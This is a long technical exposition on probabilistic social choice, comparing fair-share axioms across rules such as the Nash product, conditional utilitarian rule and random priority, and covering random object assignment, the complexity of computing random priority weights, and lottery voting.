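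Core fair share comes from cooperative game theory and requires that no group of voters has an objection. A group of s of the n voters may take its s/n share of the common pool and spend it on any mixture it chooses. The group has an objection if doing so would make at least one member better off and none worse off, even if the other voters contributed nothing. An objection by the whole electorate is a change that helps someone and hurts nobody, so core fair share implies efficiency. Therefore, by the impossibility theorem for approval ballots, no strategyproof rule can always meet it.

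Core fair share implies group fair share. If the outcomes that a group's members like received less than s/n in total, the group could assign its own s/n to them in the same proportions, making some members better off and none worse off. Group fair share implies unanimous fair share, which implies individual fair share. Average fair share also implies unanimous fair share, because voters with identical ballots each have the group's average utility.

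Neither average fair share nor core fair share implies the other. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, voter 1 likes only a, voter 2 likes a and b, voter 3 likes only b and voter 4 likes only c. The mixture puts 0.35 on each of a and b and 0.3 on c. It satisfies average fair share, since voters 1 and 2 have an average utility of 0.525, as do voters 2 and 3, and the requirement is 0.5. But it fails core fair share, because voters 1, 2 and 3 control 3/4 of the weight and could split it evenly between a and b, raising their utilities from 0.35, 0.7 and 0.35 to 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375. The mixture fails even group fair share, because a and b together get only 0.7, less than these voters' 3/4.

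For the converse, suppose voter 1 likes a and b, voter 2 likes only a, voter 3 likes b and c, and voter 4 likes only c. Let the weights be 0.25 on a, 0.3 on b and 0.45 on c. Voters 1 and 2 own half the weight and both like a, but their utilities are 0.55 and 0.25. The average is 0.4, which is below 0.5, so the mixture fails average fair share. Voter 2 would gain if the two put their half on a, but voter 1's utility would fall from 0.55 to 0.5, so voter 1 would not join. No other group has an objection either, so the mixture meets core fair share.

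### The five-voter example

In the running example, the voters who like a given outcome form a group. The table compares each group's average utility with the level that average fair share requires.

| Group | Shared outcome | Required average | CUT | Random priority | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | a | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.367 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 5 | b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | c | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
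| 1, 2 and 5 | d | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.578 | 0.6 |

The conditional utilitarian rule (CUT) gives voters 3 and 4 too little, and random priority gives two groups too little. Both mixtures also fail the core, because voters 3 and 4 could spend their joint 2/5 on a and get 0.4 each instead of 0.3 or 0.367. Voters 1, 2 and 5 have no such objection to random priority, because voters 1 and 5 already get 0.633 each and would get less if the three put their 3/5 on d.

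The Nash product rule gives voters 3 and 4 exactly what average fair share requires, and its mixture is the only one in this example that satisfies the axiom. If a, b, c and d are the weights of the four outcomes, average fair share requires 2a + b + c ≥ 4/5 for voters 3 and 4, and b + c + 3d ≥ 9/5 for voters 1, 2 and 5. Adding the two inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) + 3d ≥ 13/5. Since the weights sum to 1, the left side equals 2 + d, so d is at least 3/5. That leaves at most 2/5 for a, b and c together, so the first inequality holds only if a = 2/5 and b = c = 0.

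### Spending each share on liked outcomes

The conditional utilitarian rule and random priority meet group fair share, as does every other rule that assigns each voter's 1/n share of the probability only to outcomes that voter likes. For a group of s voters, all s shares go to outcomes that at least one member likes, so those outcomes together receive a probability of at least s/n.

Conversely, Brandl and colleagues prove in *Funding Public Projects* that any mixture that meets group fair share can be divided into n equal shares, each spent on outcomes its owner likes. Their proof uses linear programming, but there is a more direct argument. Suppose an assignment uses as much of the voters' shares as possible, but voter i still has some left because every outcome i likes is full. A voter who helped fill one of these outcomes may be able to move some spending to another outcome they like,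 making room for i. If that outcome is also full, one of its contributors may be able to move spending in turn. If any such chain ends at an outcome with room, i can spend more, so the assignment did not use as much as possible. If no chain does, consider the group made up of i and all the voters the chains reach. Every outcome they like is full, and only their own shares fill it, yet i still has some left. These outcomes therefore hold less than the group's total share, which group fair share rules out.

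The earlier improvement on CUT in the five-voter example, which puts probability 3/10 on a and 7/10 on d, violates this guarantee because voters 3 and 4 are together entitled to a probability of 2/5, but the outcomes they like receive only 3/10.

The theorem also covers people who contribute different amounts of money, with each person's contribution replacing 1/n. Brandl and colleagues show that the Nash product rule also guarantees that if a donor gives another €10, the total spent on charities the donor approves rises by at least €10. CUT offers the same guarantee, but the fair utilitarian rule does not.

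Group fair share does not require voters to combine their shares sensibly. Aziz and colleagues (2024) give an example with six voters. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all like a, and each also likes one other outcome: b₁, b₂ and b₃ in that order. Voters 4, 5 and 6 like only b₁, b₂ and b₃, in the same order. Suppose each b outcome gets probability 1/3. This mixture meets group fair share because each b outcome's probability equals the combined shares of the two voters who like it. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each get a liked outcome with probability 1/3, when they could have had 1/2 by putting their shares on a. The mixture therefore fails both average and core fair share.

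Checking for efficiency would not have revealed this problem. If voters 1, 2 and 3 have multiplier 1 and the others have multiplier 2, all four outcomes score 3, so the mixture is efficient by the test described earlier. The Nash product rule instead puts probability 1/4 on each outcome, which gives the first three voters 1/2 each and the other three 1/4 each.

### Why the Nash product rule meets both

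Let p be the Nash mixture. The proofs use two facts from earlier. First, for every outcome x, the sum S(x) of 1/uᵢ(p) over the voters who like x is at most n. Second, for any other mixture q, the sum of uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) over all voters is at most n.

**Core fair share.** Suppose a group of s voters objects by spending its shares on q. Then uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) is at least n/s for every member and more than n/s for at least one. The members' ratios alone therefore add up to more than n, which is impossible.

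**Average fair share.** Suppose s voters like x. Their terms 1/uᵢ(p) are part of S(x), so they sum to at most n and their average is at most n/s. The harmonic mean of the s utilities is therefore at least s/n. The ordinary average is at least as large as the harmonic mean, so it is also at least s/n.

The first argument can be read as a market in which each voter pays a personal price of 1/(n × uᵢ(p)) per unit of every outcome they like, and nothing for the rest. In the five-voter example, voters 3 and 4 each pay 1/2 per unit of a, and voters 1, 2 and 5 each pay 1/3 per unit of d. The mixture then costs every voter exactly 1/5, the value of their share, and no voter can afford a mixture they like better. This is a Lindahl equilibrium, a standard idea in the theory of public goods. Brandl and colleagues credit Duncan Foley with showing in 1970 that these equilibria always lie in the core.

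Aziz and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that under any rule that meets average fair share, some voter can come arbitrarily close to doubling their utility by lying. Under the Nash product rule, no voter can gain more than this. The guarantee may reduce total utility only slightly in practice. They cite a 2016 study by Fain, Goel and Munagala, which found that on some real participatory budgeting data, mixtures in the core often coincided with those that maximise total utility.

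### How far the other rules fall short

A rule meets average fair share up to a factor α if every group of s voters, out of n, who all like some outcome has an average utility of at least s/(αn). For the core, the factor is the most by which a group can multiply every member's utility using only its own shares. A factor of 1 means the rule meets the axiom in full. Aziz and colleagues worked out how large these factors get on the worst possible ballots.

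| Rule | Average fair share | Core fair share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3-multiplicative | 3/2 | grows no faster than log n |
| Maximum payment | 2 | grows like log n |
| CUT | grows like n | grows like n |
| Fair utilitarian | grows like n | grows like n |
| Uncoordinated equal shares | grows like n | grows like n |

Any rule that puts each voter's share on outcomes that voter likes gives every voter at least 1/n, so its factor is at most n. The last three rules are therefore, up to a constant, as bad as such a rule can be.

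Suppose 100 voters use CUT. The first 49 all like w, and each also likes one other outcome, different for each of them. Another 49 voters like x and all 49 of those other outcomes. The last two voters like only x. Each of the 49 other outcomes has 50 supporters, one more than w, so each of the first 49 voters gives their share to a different outcome. The remaining 51 shares go to x. The first 49 voters end up with utility 0.01 each, although they could have had 0.49 each by putting their shares on w. With n voters, ballots of this kind can leave such a group with utilities n/2 − 1 times smaller than its members could have had.

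As in the five-voter example, CUT gives full weight to supporters even when another outcome already serves them well. The fair utilitarian rule's rising multipliers are not enough to prevent this problem, and the rule's factor on similar ballots is n/3 − 1.

The table omits random priority, but the earlier example with ten teams of ten illustrates its shortfall. Average fair share requires an average of 0.1 for each team, and random priority gives about 0.027. On the most wasteful ballots that Aziz and colleagues construct for random priority, its factor grows at least as fast as n/ln n for both axioms. The egalitarian rule's factor for average fair share grows with the number of outcomes. Approval voting has no finite factor because it can leave a group with nothing.

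The maximum payment rule does much better because it counts only voters who still have their share. Suppose s voters all like x. While any of them still have their shares, the next outcome the rule picks receives at least as many shares as x would. The first of the s voters to give their share therefore gives it to an outcome with a weight of at least s/n, the second to one with at least (s − 1)/n, and so on down to 1/n. These bounds average (s + 1)/(2n), which is more than half of s/n.

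The logarithm in the core column comes from the same bounds, which imply that S(x) is at most n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s), and so at most n × (1 + ln n). The argument for the Nash product rule then gives a factor of at most 1 + ln n. With 1,000 voters this is below 8, while CUT's factor can reach 499. Aziz and colleagues show that any mixture with a factor of α for average fair share has a factor of at most α(1 + ln n) for the core, and that any mixture with a factor of α for the core has a factor of at most 2α for average fair share.

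The 1/3-multiplicative rule lowers the factor from 2 to 3/2, the lowest possible for any sequential payment rule. But it is not monotonic, and the better worst case does not seem worth losing that property.

### Electorates that split into camps

Suppose the five voters share a budget with 15 other people, who like only outcomes e and f, which none of the five likes. Ideally, the five would get a quarter of the budget and divide it as they would have alone, and disagreements between supporters of e and f would not affect them. Aziz and colleagues call the last of these properties decentralisation. They prove that random priority, CUT and the Nash product rule satisfy it and give each camp a weight in proportion to its size.

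- **CUT.** Each share stays inside its owner's camp, and so does the support for every outcome. The five voters spend their shares exactly as before, each worth 1/20 instead of 1/5, so d gets 3/20.
- **Random priority.** The first voter comes from the camp of five with probability 1/4. The newcomers are then irrelevant wherever they stand in the order, and the five are in random order among themselves.
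- **Nash product.** If a camp of k voters receives total weight λ, each member's utility is λ times what it would be if the camp decided alone. The product of utilities therefore contains the factor λᵏ, whatever happens inside the camp. Over all camps, the product of these factors is largest when each λ is k/n.

Approval voting and the egalitarian rule both fail. Suppose voter 1 likes only a, voter 2 only b and voter 3 only c. Both rules give each outcome a weight of 1/3. If voter 3 switches to liking only b, approval voting gives all the weight to b, and voter 1's utility falls from 1/3 to 0. The egalitarian rule splits the weight equally between a and b, and voter 1's utility rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In both cases, voter 1's utility changes because voters 2 and 3 now agree.

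The protection holds only if the camps share no approved outcome. In the example with 100 voters, the first 49 would have been a separate camp if the supporters of x had not also approved the further outcomes of those 49. CUT would then have counted 49 supporters for w and one for each further outcome, and would have given each of the 49 voters 0.49.

### Merging two electorates

If two districts vote separately on the same outcomes and reach the same mixture, pooling their ballots should presumably not change it. Aziz and colleagues call this property weak population consistency. The earlier example of CUT failing it uses these ballots.

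| Ballot | District 1 | District 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| a and c | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only b | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| b and c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only c | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In District 2, the voter who likes both b and c gives their share to b, which has three supporters against two for c. In the pooled vote c has seven supporters and b has six, so this voter's share moves to c, and b falls from 30% in each district to 25%. c leads b only because four voters in District 1 approve it, although their own shares go to a.

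The fair utilitarian rule fails the same test. In an example with two districts of 14 voters each, b gets 28.6% in each district but 32.1% when the districts vote together. The Nash product rule passes because a mixture that maximises the product of utilities in each district also maximises the product of all voters' utilities.

A stricter form of this condition comes close to singling out the Nash product rule. It applies to rules that may return several tied mixtures, and requires that when the results of two electorates overlap, the pooled vote returns exactly the overlap. Brandl and colleagues describe a 2014 theorem by Guerdjikova and Nehring showing that the Nash product rule is the only rule that meets this requirement along with two technical conditions and three modest ones. The modest conditions are that dominated outcomes get nothing, that deleting an outcome that has no weight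 changes nothing, and that when every ballot names a single outcome, each voter's share goes to the outcome they named.

When the districts' results are merely similar, however, pooling under the Nash product rule can give a share to an outcome that received nothing in either district. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, one district has 50 voters who like only a, 50 who like a and b, 49 who like b and c, and 49 who like only c. In the other, 200 voters like a and b, one likes only a and one likes only c. Both districts rank a first and c second and give b nothing, but b gets 32% of the pooled vote. In each district, b was close to receiving a share. S(b) was 198 in the first, exactly the level at which an outcome can receive weight, and 201 in the second, where that level was 202. Under the maximum payment rule, b gets nothing in either district or in the pooled vote.

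## Assigning one object to each person

So far, an outcome has been something the whole group shares, such as a meeting time or a budget. Random priority is also commonly used to assign things that only one person can have, such as dormitory rooms, offices or school places. The voters are then the people who want an object, and an outcome specifies which object each person gets. Each person is indifferent among all outcomes that give them the same object.

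A person with a strict ranking of the objects still has only a weak ranking of the outcomes, meaning one with ties. With four people and four objects, six of the 24 possible assignments tie for first place, because once a person has their favorite object, the other three can go to the other three people in six ways.

Under random priority, the first person in the order keeps only the assignments that give them their favourite object, in effect taking it. The next person takes their favourite of those left, and so on until the objects or the people run out. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, gives the example of Amsterdam, which assigns pupils to secondary schools this way, using ranked lists the pupils submit beforehand. A school with 100 places counts as 100 copies of one object.

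As in the general case, the procedure is strategyproof and never produces a dominated assignment. For objects, every undominated assignment also results from some order. Ben Zaquen and Holzman give a short proof. In an undominated assignment, at least one person must hold their favourite object. If nobody did, either someone's favourite would be unclaimed and they could take it, or each person could point to whoever holds their favourite, and the pointing would form a circle whose members could all gain by passing objects along it. The order can therefore start with a person who holds their favourite, and repeating the argument without that person and object gives the rest of the order.

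### Two objects for four people

Suppose there are four people and only two objects, a and b, so two people get nothing. Persons 1 and 2 prefer a to b, persons 3 and 4 prefer b to a, and everyone prefers either object to nothing.

Person 1 comes first with probability 1/4 and takes a. Person 1 comes second with probability 1/4, and then a is still there if person 3 or 4 came first, which has probability 2/3. Otherwise only b is left. Person 1 therefore gets

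- a with probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12,
- b with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12,
- nothing with probability 1/2.

The other three have the same chances of their first and second choices. If the organisers instead tossed one coin between persons 1 and 2 for a, and another between persons 3 and 4 for b, everyone would get their favourite with probability 1/2. All four would prefer this under any utilities that fit their rankings, because each would trade a 1/12 chance of their second choice for a 1/12 chance of their favourite.

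No draw produces a wasteful assignment, so letting people swap objects afterwards does not help. If persons 1 and 2 come first, for example, one of them gets b, but persons 3 and 4 have nothing to offer in exchange. Before the draw, however, person 1 could give person 3 a 1/12 chance of b in return for a 1/12 chance of a, and both would gain.

The waste can persist with more people. If r of n people prefer object a to object b, each of them receives a with probability 1/n + (n − r)/(n(n − 1)), according to Ben Zaquen and Holzman's formula. With 100 people split evenly, this probability is about 1.5%, but it could be 2% if a went only to people who prefer it.

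This waste shrinks when each object has many copies. Suppose there are 100 copies of a and 100 of b, with 200 people preferring each. The first 200 people in the order take all the copies, and usually about half of them want a, so only a few have to take their second choice. A person's chance of getting their second choice falls from 1/12 to about 1/100. Che and Kojima proved in 2010 that this waste disappears in the limit of large markets, according to *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair* (Pycia and Troyan, 2024). It is therefore a smaller worry for school places than for a handful of offices.

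### The probabilistic serial rule

*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) proposed a rule that avoids this waste by handing out probabilities instead of objects. Aziz and Brandl (2022) describe it as a meal. Everyone starts eating their favourite object at the same speed. When an object is gone, the people who were eating it move on to their favourite of those left. The fraction of an object a person eats is their probability of getting it. In the example, persons 1 and 2 eat a while persons 3 and 4 eat b, and both objects are gone when each person has eaten half of their favourite. The organisers then draw a complete assignment from a lottery that matches these probabilities. Such a lottery always exists, as Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) point out in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*.

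The result is always efficient in the stronger sense and envy-free, meaning nobody would prefer another person's probabilities to their own under any utilities that fit their ranking. Random priority can fail this test too. Suppose person 1 ranks three objects a, b, c, person 2 ranks them a, c, b, and person 3 ranks them b, a, c.

| | Person 1's chances of a, b, c | Person 3's chances of a, b, c |
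|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0, 5/6, 1/6 |
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |

If person 1 values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, random priority gives them an expected utility of 0.65, but they would get 0.75 from person 3's chances. Under probabilistic serial, they get 0.725 from their own chances and would get 0.675 from person 3's.

The disadvantage is that a person can gain by lying. Suppose person 2 instead ranks a, b, c and person 3 ranks b, c, a. If person 1 is honest, persons 1 and 2 share object a, and person 3 meanwhile eats half of b. All three then share the other half of b. Person 1 gets a with probability 1/2 and b with probability 1/6, worth 0.65. If person 1 claims to prefer b, persons 1 and 3 share b first, and person 2 meanwhile eats half of a. Persons 1 and 2 then share the other half of a. Person 1 gets b with probability 1/2 and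 a with probability 1/4, worth 0.70. The rule satisfies only the weaker version of strategyproofness, because the lie lowers person 1's chance of getting the favourite and so does not help under some utilities that fit the ranking.

Probabilistic serial is, however, fully strategyproof when there are only two objects. *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2002) studies another case, where people agree on the ranking of the objects and differ only in which ones they would rather do without. In that case, probabilistic serial is also strategyproof, and it improves on random priority.

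### Whether three axioms single out random priority

The usual case for random priority is that it is strategyproof, ex post efficient and treats equals equally. Equal treatment here means that people with the same ranking have the same chance of each object. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) describes the choice between random priority and probabilistic serial as a widely discussed trade-off. The trade-off is real, because Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that, with four or more people and equally many objects, no strategyproof rule that treats equals equally is always efficient in the stronger sense. Ben Zaquen and Holzman credit Nesterov with a similar impossibility for envy-freeness.

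This leaves open whether any other rule has the three properties that random priority has. Gibbard's theorem suggested that there might be none, since it singles out random dictatorship for strict rankings of outcomes. Here, two rules count as the same if they always give each person the same chance of each object, even if they assign different probabilities to complete assignments.

For three people and three objects, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that random priority is the only such rule. To see how the axioms fix the probabilities, suppose all three people rank a first but disagree about the order of the other two objects.

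1. If persons 2 and 3 both copied person 1's ranking, equal treatment would give each of the three a 1/3 chance of a.
2. Let person 2 return to their true ranking. Strategyproofness does not allow person 2's chance of a to change when only lower-ranked objects change places, so it stays at 1/3. Persons 1 and 3 still have the same ranking, so they share the other 2/3 equally.
3. Let person 3 return as well. By the same argument, person 3's chance stays at 1/3. If person 3 returns before person 2, it is person 2's chance that stays at 1/3, so person 1 must also have 1/3.

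Several researchers later confirmed the result for four people and four objects by computer. Brandt and colleagues reported a computer proof for up to five, but withdrew it because they doubted their program. In *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, Basteck and Ehlers (2025) showed that the result fails whenever there are at least five people and at least five objects, by giving rival rules for every such problem.

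Ben Zaquen and Holzman completed the classification in 2026. According to their theorem, other rules satisfy the axioms except in the two cases mentioned earlier, when there are at most three people or when there are four people and four objects.

### How a rival rule is built

The example with two objects and four people leaves room for rival rules. Under any rule that satisfies the axioms, each person gets one of the two objects with probability 1/2. Person 1 can get b in an undominated assignment only if person 2 has a, because otherwise person 3 or 4 would have a and would want to swap it for b. The chance that person 1 or 2 has b is therefore at most the chance that one of them has a, so each must get a with probability at least 1/4. That probability can be at most 1/2, since only one of them can have a.

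Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that every value from 1/4 to 1/2 is possible. Whichever value the organisers choose, a person who ranks a first gets it with probability at least 1/4, and a person who ranks b first gets a with probability at most 1/4, so lying cannot help. Random priority uses 5/12, but everyone would prefer 1/2. Always choosing 1/2 gives the probabilistic serial rule, which with four people differs from random priority only when they split two against two. With two objects, organisers can therefore remove the waste without giving up any of the three axioms.

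A larger rival can contain this small one. Suppose there are five people and three objects.

1. The organisers draw one person at random, who takes their favourite object.
2. If a and b are left, the other four divide them by the better rule. If any other pair is left, they continue with random priority.

The first person has no reason to lie, and the others cannot affect which objects are left for them. Because the organisers choose the first person at random, people with the same ranking have the same chances. Ben Zaquen and Holzman use this construction to show that another rule with all three properties dominates random priority whenever there are at least two more people than objects.

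Their proof seems to have a gap for four people with three objects and for five people with four. The rival rule for these sizes starts by always letting person 1 choose first. For certain rankings, it then gives the last person a small part of person 1's chance of object a in exchange for some chance of person 1's second choice, but only if the last person prefers a to that second choice. Suppose person 1 ranks a, b, c and the last of four people ranks c, a, b. Person 1 can prevent the exchange, and get a for certain, by claiming that c is their second choice. This rule is therefore not strategyproof, though another construction may work for these two sizes.

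When there is an object for everyone, random priority is harder to improve on. Basteck and Ehlers prove that no strategyproof and boundedly invariant rule dominates it. Under a boundedly invariant rule, a person who reorders only the objects they rank below x does not change anybody's chance of getting x. Basteck notes that the alternative rule proposed by Basteck and Ehlers still gives people a higher-ranked object on average than random priority does. Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that, for sufficiently large problems, random priority is not the only rule that satisfies both the three axioms and bounded invariance.

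### Stronger axioms that leave only random priority

Basteck obtains uniqueness for any number of people and objects by replacing strategyproofness with probabilistic monotonicity. This axiom requires that the probability of an assignment does not fall when rankings change, as long as nobody moves a new object above the one they receive in that assignment. When people rank outcomes strictly, the axiom is equivalent to strategyproofness, so Basteck's theorem is a close counterpart of Gibbard's. For objects the axiom is stronger, because strategyproofness limits only how a person's ranking affects their own chances, whereas monotonicity applies to each complete assignment.

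The two-object example shows the difference. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 prefer a and only person 4 prefers b. The assignment that gives a to person 1 and b to person 2 has probability 1/12 under both random priority and the rival. Now person 3 switches to preferring b. Person 3 receives no object in this assignment, which is their worst outcome before and after the switch, so the axiom does not allow the assignment's probability to fall. It stays at 1/12 under random priority, because persons 1 and 2 still have to come first and second, but drops to zero under the rival, because person 2 can no longer get b.

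Basteck finds the axiom attractive because it makes an assignment more likely as people come to like it more. In this example, though, the axiom protects an assignment that contributes to the waste, and all four people would be better off under the rule that violates the axiom. The theorem explains what is special about random priority, but it is a weaker argument for using random priority when objects are scarce.

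The proof works by making the rankings more alike. Suppose a rule satisfies the axioms but gives some assignment a different probability from random priority. The assignment must be undominated, so it results from some order of the people. Let z be the object of the person who chooses last. Everyone else prefers their own object to z, so they can all move z to the bottom of their rankings without changing this assignment's probability under either rule. Repeating such steps with other objects leads to a case where the two rules still differ but the remaining disagreement concerns only people with identical rankings. There, equal treatment does not allow a difference. (Basteck applies equal treatment to complete assignments, so that exchanging the objects of two people with the same ranking does not change an assignment's probability.)

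Pycia and Troyan strengthen strategyproofness in another way. A procedure is obviously strategyproof if, whenever a person has to choose, the worst possible result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best possible result of doing anything else. Random priority is obviously strategyproof if people choose in turn, because each person gets the object they pick. It is not if they submit rankings beforehand, as in Amsterdam, because an honest ranking can still leave a pupil with a bad school if the pupil comes late in the order, while a false one can lead to a better school if the pupil comes early. A pupil who understands the procedure can work out that lying never helps, but only by thinking through the possible orders.

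Pycia and Troyan prove that, when there are as many objects as people, every procedure that is obviously strategyproof, ex post efficient and symmetric gives the same probabilities as random priority. Symmetry requires that if any two people exchange rankings, they also exchange chances, which is a stronger condition than equal treatment of equals.

The procedures can look quite different. In one example, the first of three players may take x or y, or wait. If the first player waits, the second may take y, which leaves x for the third and z for the first. If the second player also waits, the third takes any object and the others divide the rest. This game favours some roles, but if the organisers assign the roles at random, it produces the same lottery as random priority. The proof matches each way of assigning the roles with an order of the people that gives each person the same object.

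Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, and independently Knuth, proved in the 1990s that when there are equally many people and objects, random priority gives exactly the same lottery as the following trading procedure. Each person receives one object at random and points to the owner of their favourite. Everyone in a closed circle takes their favourite object and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining objects.

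With the rankings from the envy example, three of the six ways to hand out the starting objects lead, after trading, to person 1 having a, person 2 having c and person 3 having b. Three of the six orders under random priority lead to the same assignment, and every other assignment also has the same probability under both methods. This follows from Basteck's theorem, because trading from any fixed starting objects satisfies monotonicity and leaves no further gains from exchange, and handing out the starting objects at random adds equal treatment. Trading freely from a random start therefore gives the same probabilities as drawing an order, and the same waste, if any.

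## Computing the mixture, and choosing whether to draw, divide or average

A single random priority draw is easy to run. Each of the n voters looks through the list of m outcomes once, so the draw takes at most about n × m steps.

Dividing a budget or a timetable requires the weights themselves, which can be much harder to find. Aziz and Mestre (2014), in *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship*, mention allocating seats in a parliament as another use that requires them.

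The weights are easy to compute under some rules. For the conditional utilitarian rule (CUT), the organisers count each outcome's supporters and then go through the ballots once. According to Aziz and colleagues in *Fair mixing*, the egalitarian rule takes at most n + 1 linear programs, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

The Nash product rule needs numerical optimisation because, as Brandl and colleagues point out, its weights can be irrational. Suppose four voters approve {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {c}. The rule gives a and b a weight of (7 − √17)/16 each, or about 18%, and c the remaining 64%. Organisers have to round these weights, but they can check how close the rounded mixture is to the optimum. If the largest of its sums S(x), defined earlier, is 1% above n, no other mixture has a geometric mean of utilities more than 1% higher.

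### Why random priority is hard to compute exactly

The obvious way to find random priority's weights is to go through all n! orders of the voters. Ten voters have 3.6 million orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Aziz and colleagues (2013) prove that computing an outcome's exact weight is #P-complete, even with approval ballots.

The class #P contains problems of counting solutions when any proposed solution is easy to check. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in the class, which most researchers consider very unlikely. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. *Hardness of Counting Orderings* (Arenas, Schild and Subercaseaux, 2026) traces this observation to Leslie Valiant's work in 1979. For random priority, the test described earlier quickly finds an order in which a given outcome wins, if there is one, but counting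 all such orders is hard.

The proof turns a known #P-complete problem about covers into a vote. Suppose n experts each know some of the topics on a list. A group of experts is a cover if its members together know every topic, and the problem is to count the covers of each size.

1. Each topic is an outcome, and there is one further outcome, a.
2. Each expert is a voter who likes a and all the topics they do not know.
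3. There are also k "blockers", voters who like every topic but not a.

As the experts take their turns, they strike out the topics they know. If the experts before the first blocker form a cover, only a is left and it wins. Otherwise some topic is still on the list, and the blocker strikes out a. If cⱼ is the number of covers with j experts, the number of orders in which a wins is

the sum over j of cⱼ × j! × k × (n + k − j − 1)!.

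For example, suppose one expert knows x, another knows y, and a third knows both. The third expert alone forms a cover, as do all three pairs and the full group. With one blocker, a wins in 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 of the 24 orders. Repeating the vote with k = 1, 2, …, n blockers gives n equations that determine all the cⱼ. Anyone who could compute the weights quickly could therefore count covers quickly.

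Deciding whether a weight reaches a given threshold is also hard. Each weight is a whole number divided by n!, so if this decision were easy, a binary search over thresholds would quickly find the exact weight.

The difficulty comes from the number of different ballots rather than the number of voters. Once one voter has had a turn, others with the same ballot strike out nothing more. Aziz and Mestre use this to avoid listing the orders. Let B be the set of ballots that have not yet come up, t the number of voters who cast one of them, and t_b the number who cast ballot b. The chance that x wins from this point is

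W(B) = the sum of (t_b/t) × W(B without b) over all ballots b in B that would keep x on the list,

and W is 1 when no ballots are left. In the earlier example where three voters like only a, three like only b and four like both, this gives a chance of 3/10 + 4/10 × 3/6 = 1/2 for a.

The method has to consider every subset of the different ballots that voters cast. With four outcomes, there are at most 15 different approval ballots and so at most 32,768 subsets, even with a million voters. A computer can handle that many, and can also handle the roughly one million subsets of 20 different ballots, but 60 different ballots have about 10¹⁸ subsets.

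### Estimating the weights

For larger problems, the organisers can estimate each outcome's probability by drawing many random orders and recording how often it wins. By Hoeffding's inequality, with k orders, the probability that the estimate for one outcome is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). *Estimating the Expected Social Welfare and Cost of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Caragiannis and Homrighausen, 2024) includes this inequality among its tools. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, k must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,500, regardless of the number of voters. About 30,000 orders are enough to estimate ten outcomes at once with the same error and confidence, while an error of 0.001 for a single outcome requires about 1.8 million.

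A city can divide its budget according to such an estimate without giving voters a reason to lie, as long as it draws the orders before it sees the ballots. But with 100,000 voters and 18,500 orders, most voters never come first, and some may end up with nothing they like. The city can restore the guarantee of 1/n by putting every voter first equally often and drawing only the rest of each order at random.

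Sampling works less well for very small weights, since an error of 0.01 is ten times a weight of 0.001. A more demanding goal is a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS), a fast method that estimates every weight to within a chosen percentage of its true value.

When people choose objects, no fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) exists for the assignment probabilities under standard assumptions. Saban and Sethuraman (2013), in *The Complexity of Computing the Random Priority Allocation Matrix*, show that it is hard even to decide whether a person has any chance of getting a given object. An FPRAS could decide this, because its estimate is zero only if the true probability is zero.

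For shared outcomes, the test for positive weight is fast, so this argument does not apply. In *Fair mixing* (2017), Aziz and colleagues called the existence of an FPRAS an open question, and it still seems to be unanswered. But the vote with experts and blockers, with n experts and n² − n blockers, suggests that no FPRAS exists.

- If some s experts form a cover, they all come before the blockers with probability at least 1/n^(2s), so a has at least that weight.
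- If every cover needs at least 3s experts, that many must come before the first blocker, which has probability at most 1/n^(3s).

An FPRAS could distinguish these two cases. Telling them apart is known to be NP-hard, so an FPRAS would provide fast randomised methods for every problem in NP, including many that researchers believe have none. This hardness makes little difference to a budget, because the weights in question are far too small to pay out.

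Organisers who assign objects may also want to estimate the total value random priority produces, so they can compare it with other procedures. Caragiannis and Homrighausen show that for n people and a relative error of ε, the number of sampled orders needed grows in proportion to n/ε². If the total is instead a sum of distances, a rare order can produce a total up to about 2ⁿ times the minimum, and a plain average may miss that order. They therefore take the median of several averages, which requires a number of orders proportional to n³/ε².

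### Whether to draw at all

Drawing a single ballot to decide a political election is called lottery voting. *Lottery Voting*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, calls a 1984 *Yale Law Journal* article by Akhil Reed Amar the most notable philosophical discussion of the idea. Amar wrote about electing representatives this way, where each district would draw one ballot and elect the candidate named on it.

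Defenders of lottery voting favor it mainly because it gives groups influence in proportion to their numbers. Suppose a party has 30% of the vote in each of 100 districts, and a rival has 55% in each. The rival wins every seat under plurality voting, but under lottery voting the smaller party wins 30 seats on average, and usually between 21 and 39.

No vote is wasted either. In a district with 50,000 voters, each vote adds 1/50,000 to a candidate's chance of winning, whether the candidate is far ahead or far behind. A candidate with 70% support loses three times in ten, so no seat is safe and candidates always gain by persuading more people. Redrawing the boundaries between districts of equal size doesn't change a party's expected number of seats, because that depends only on its total vote.

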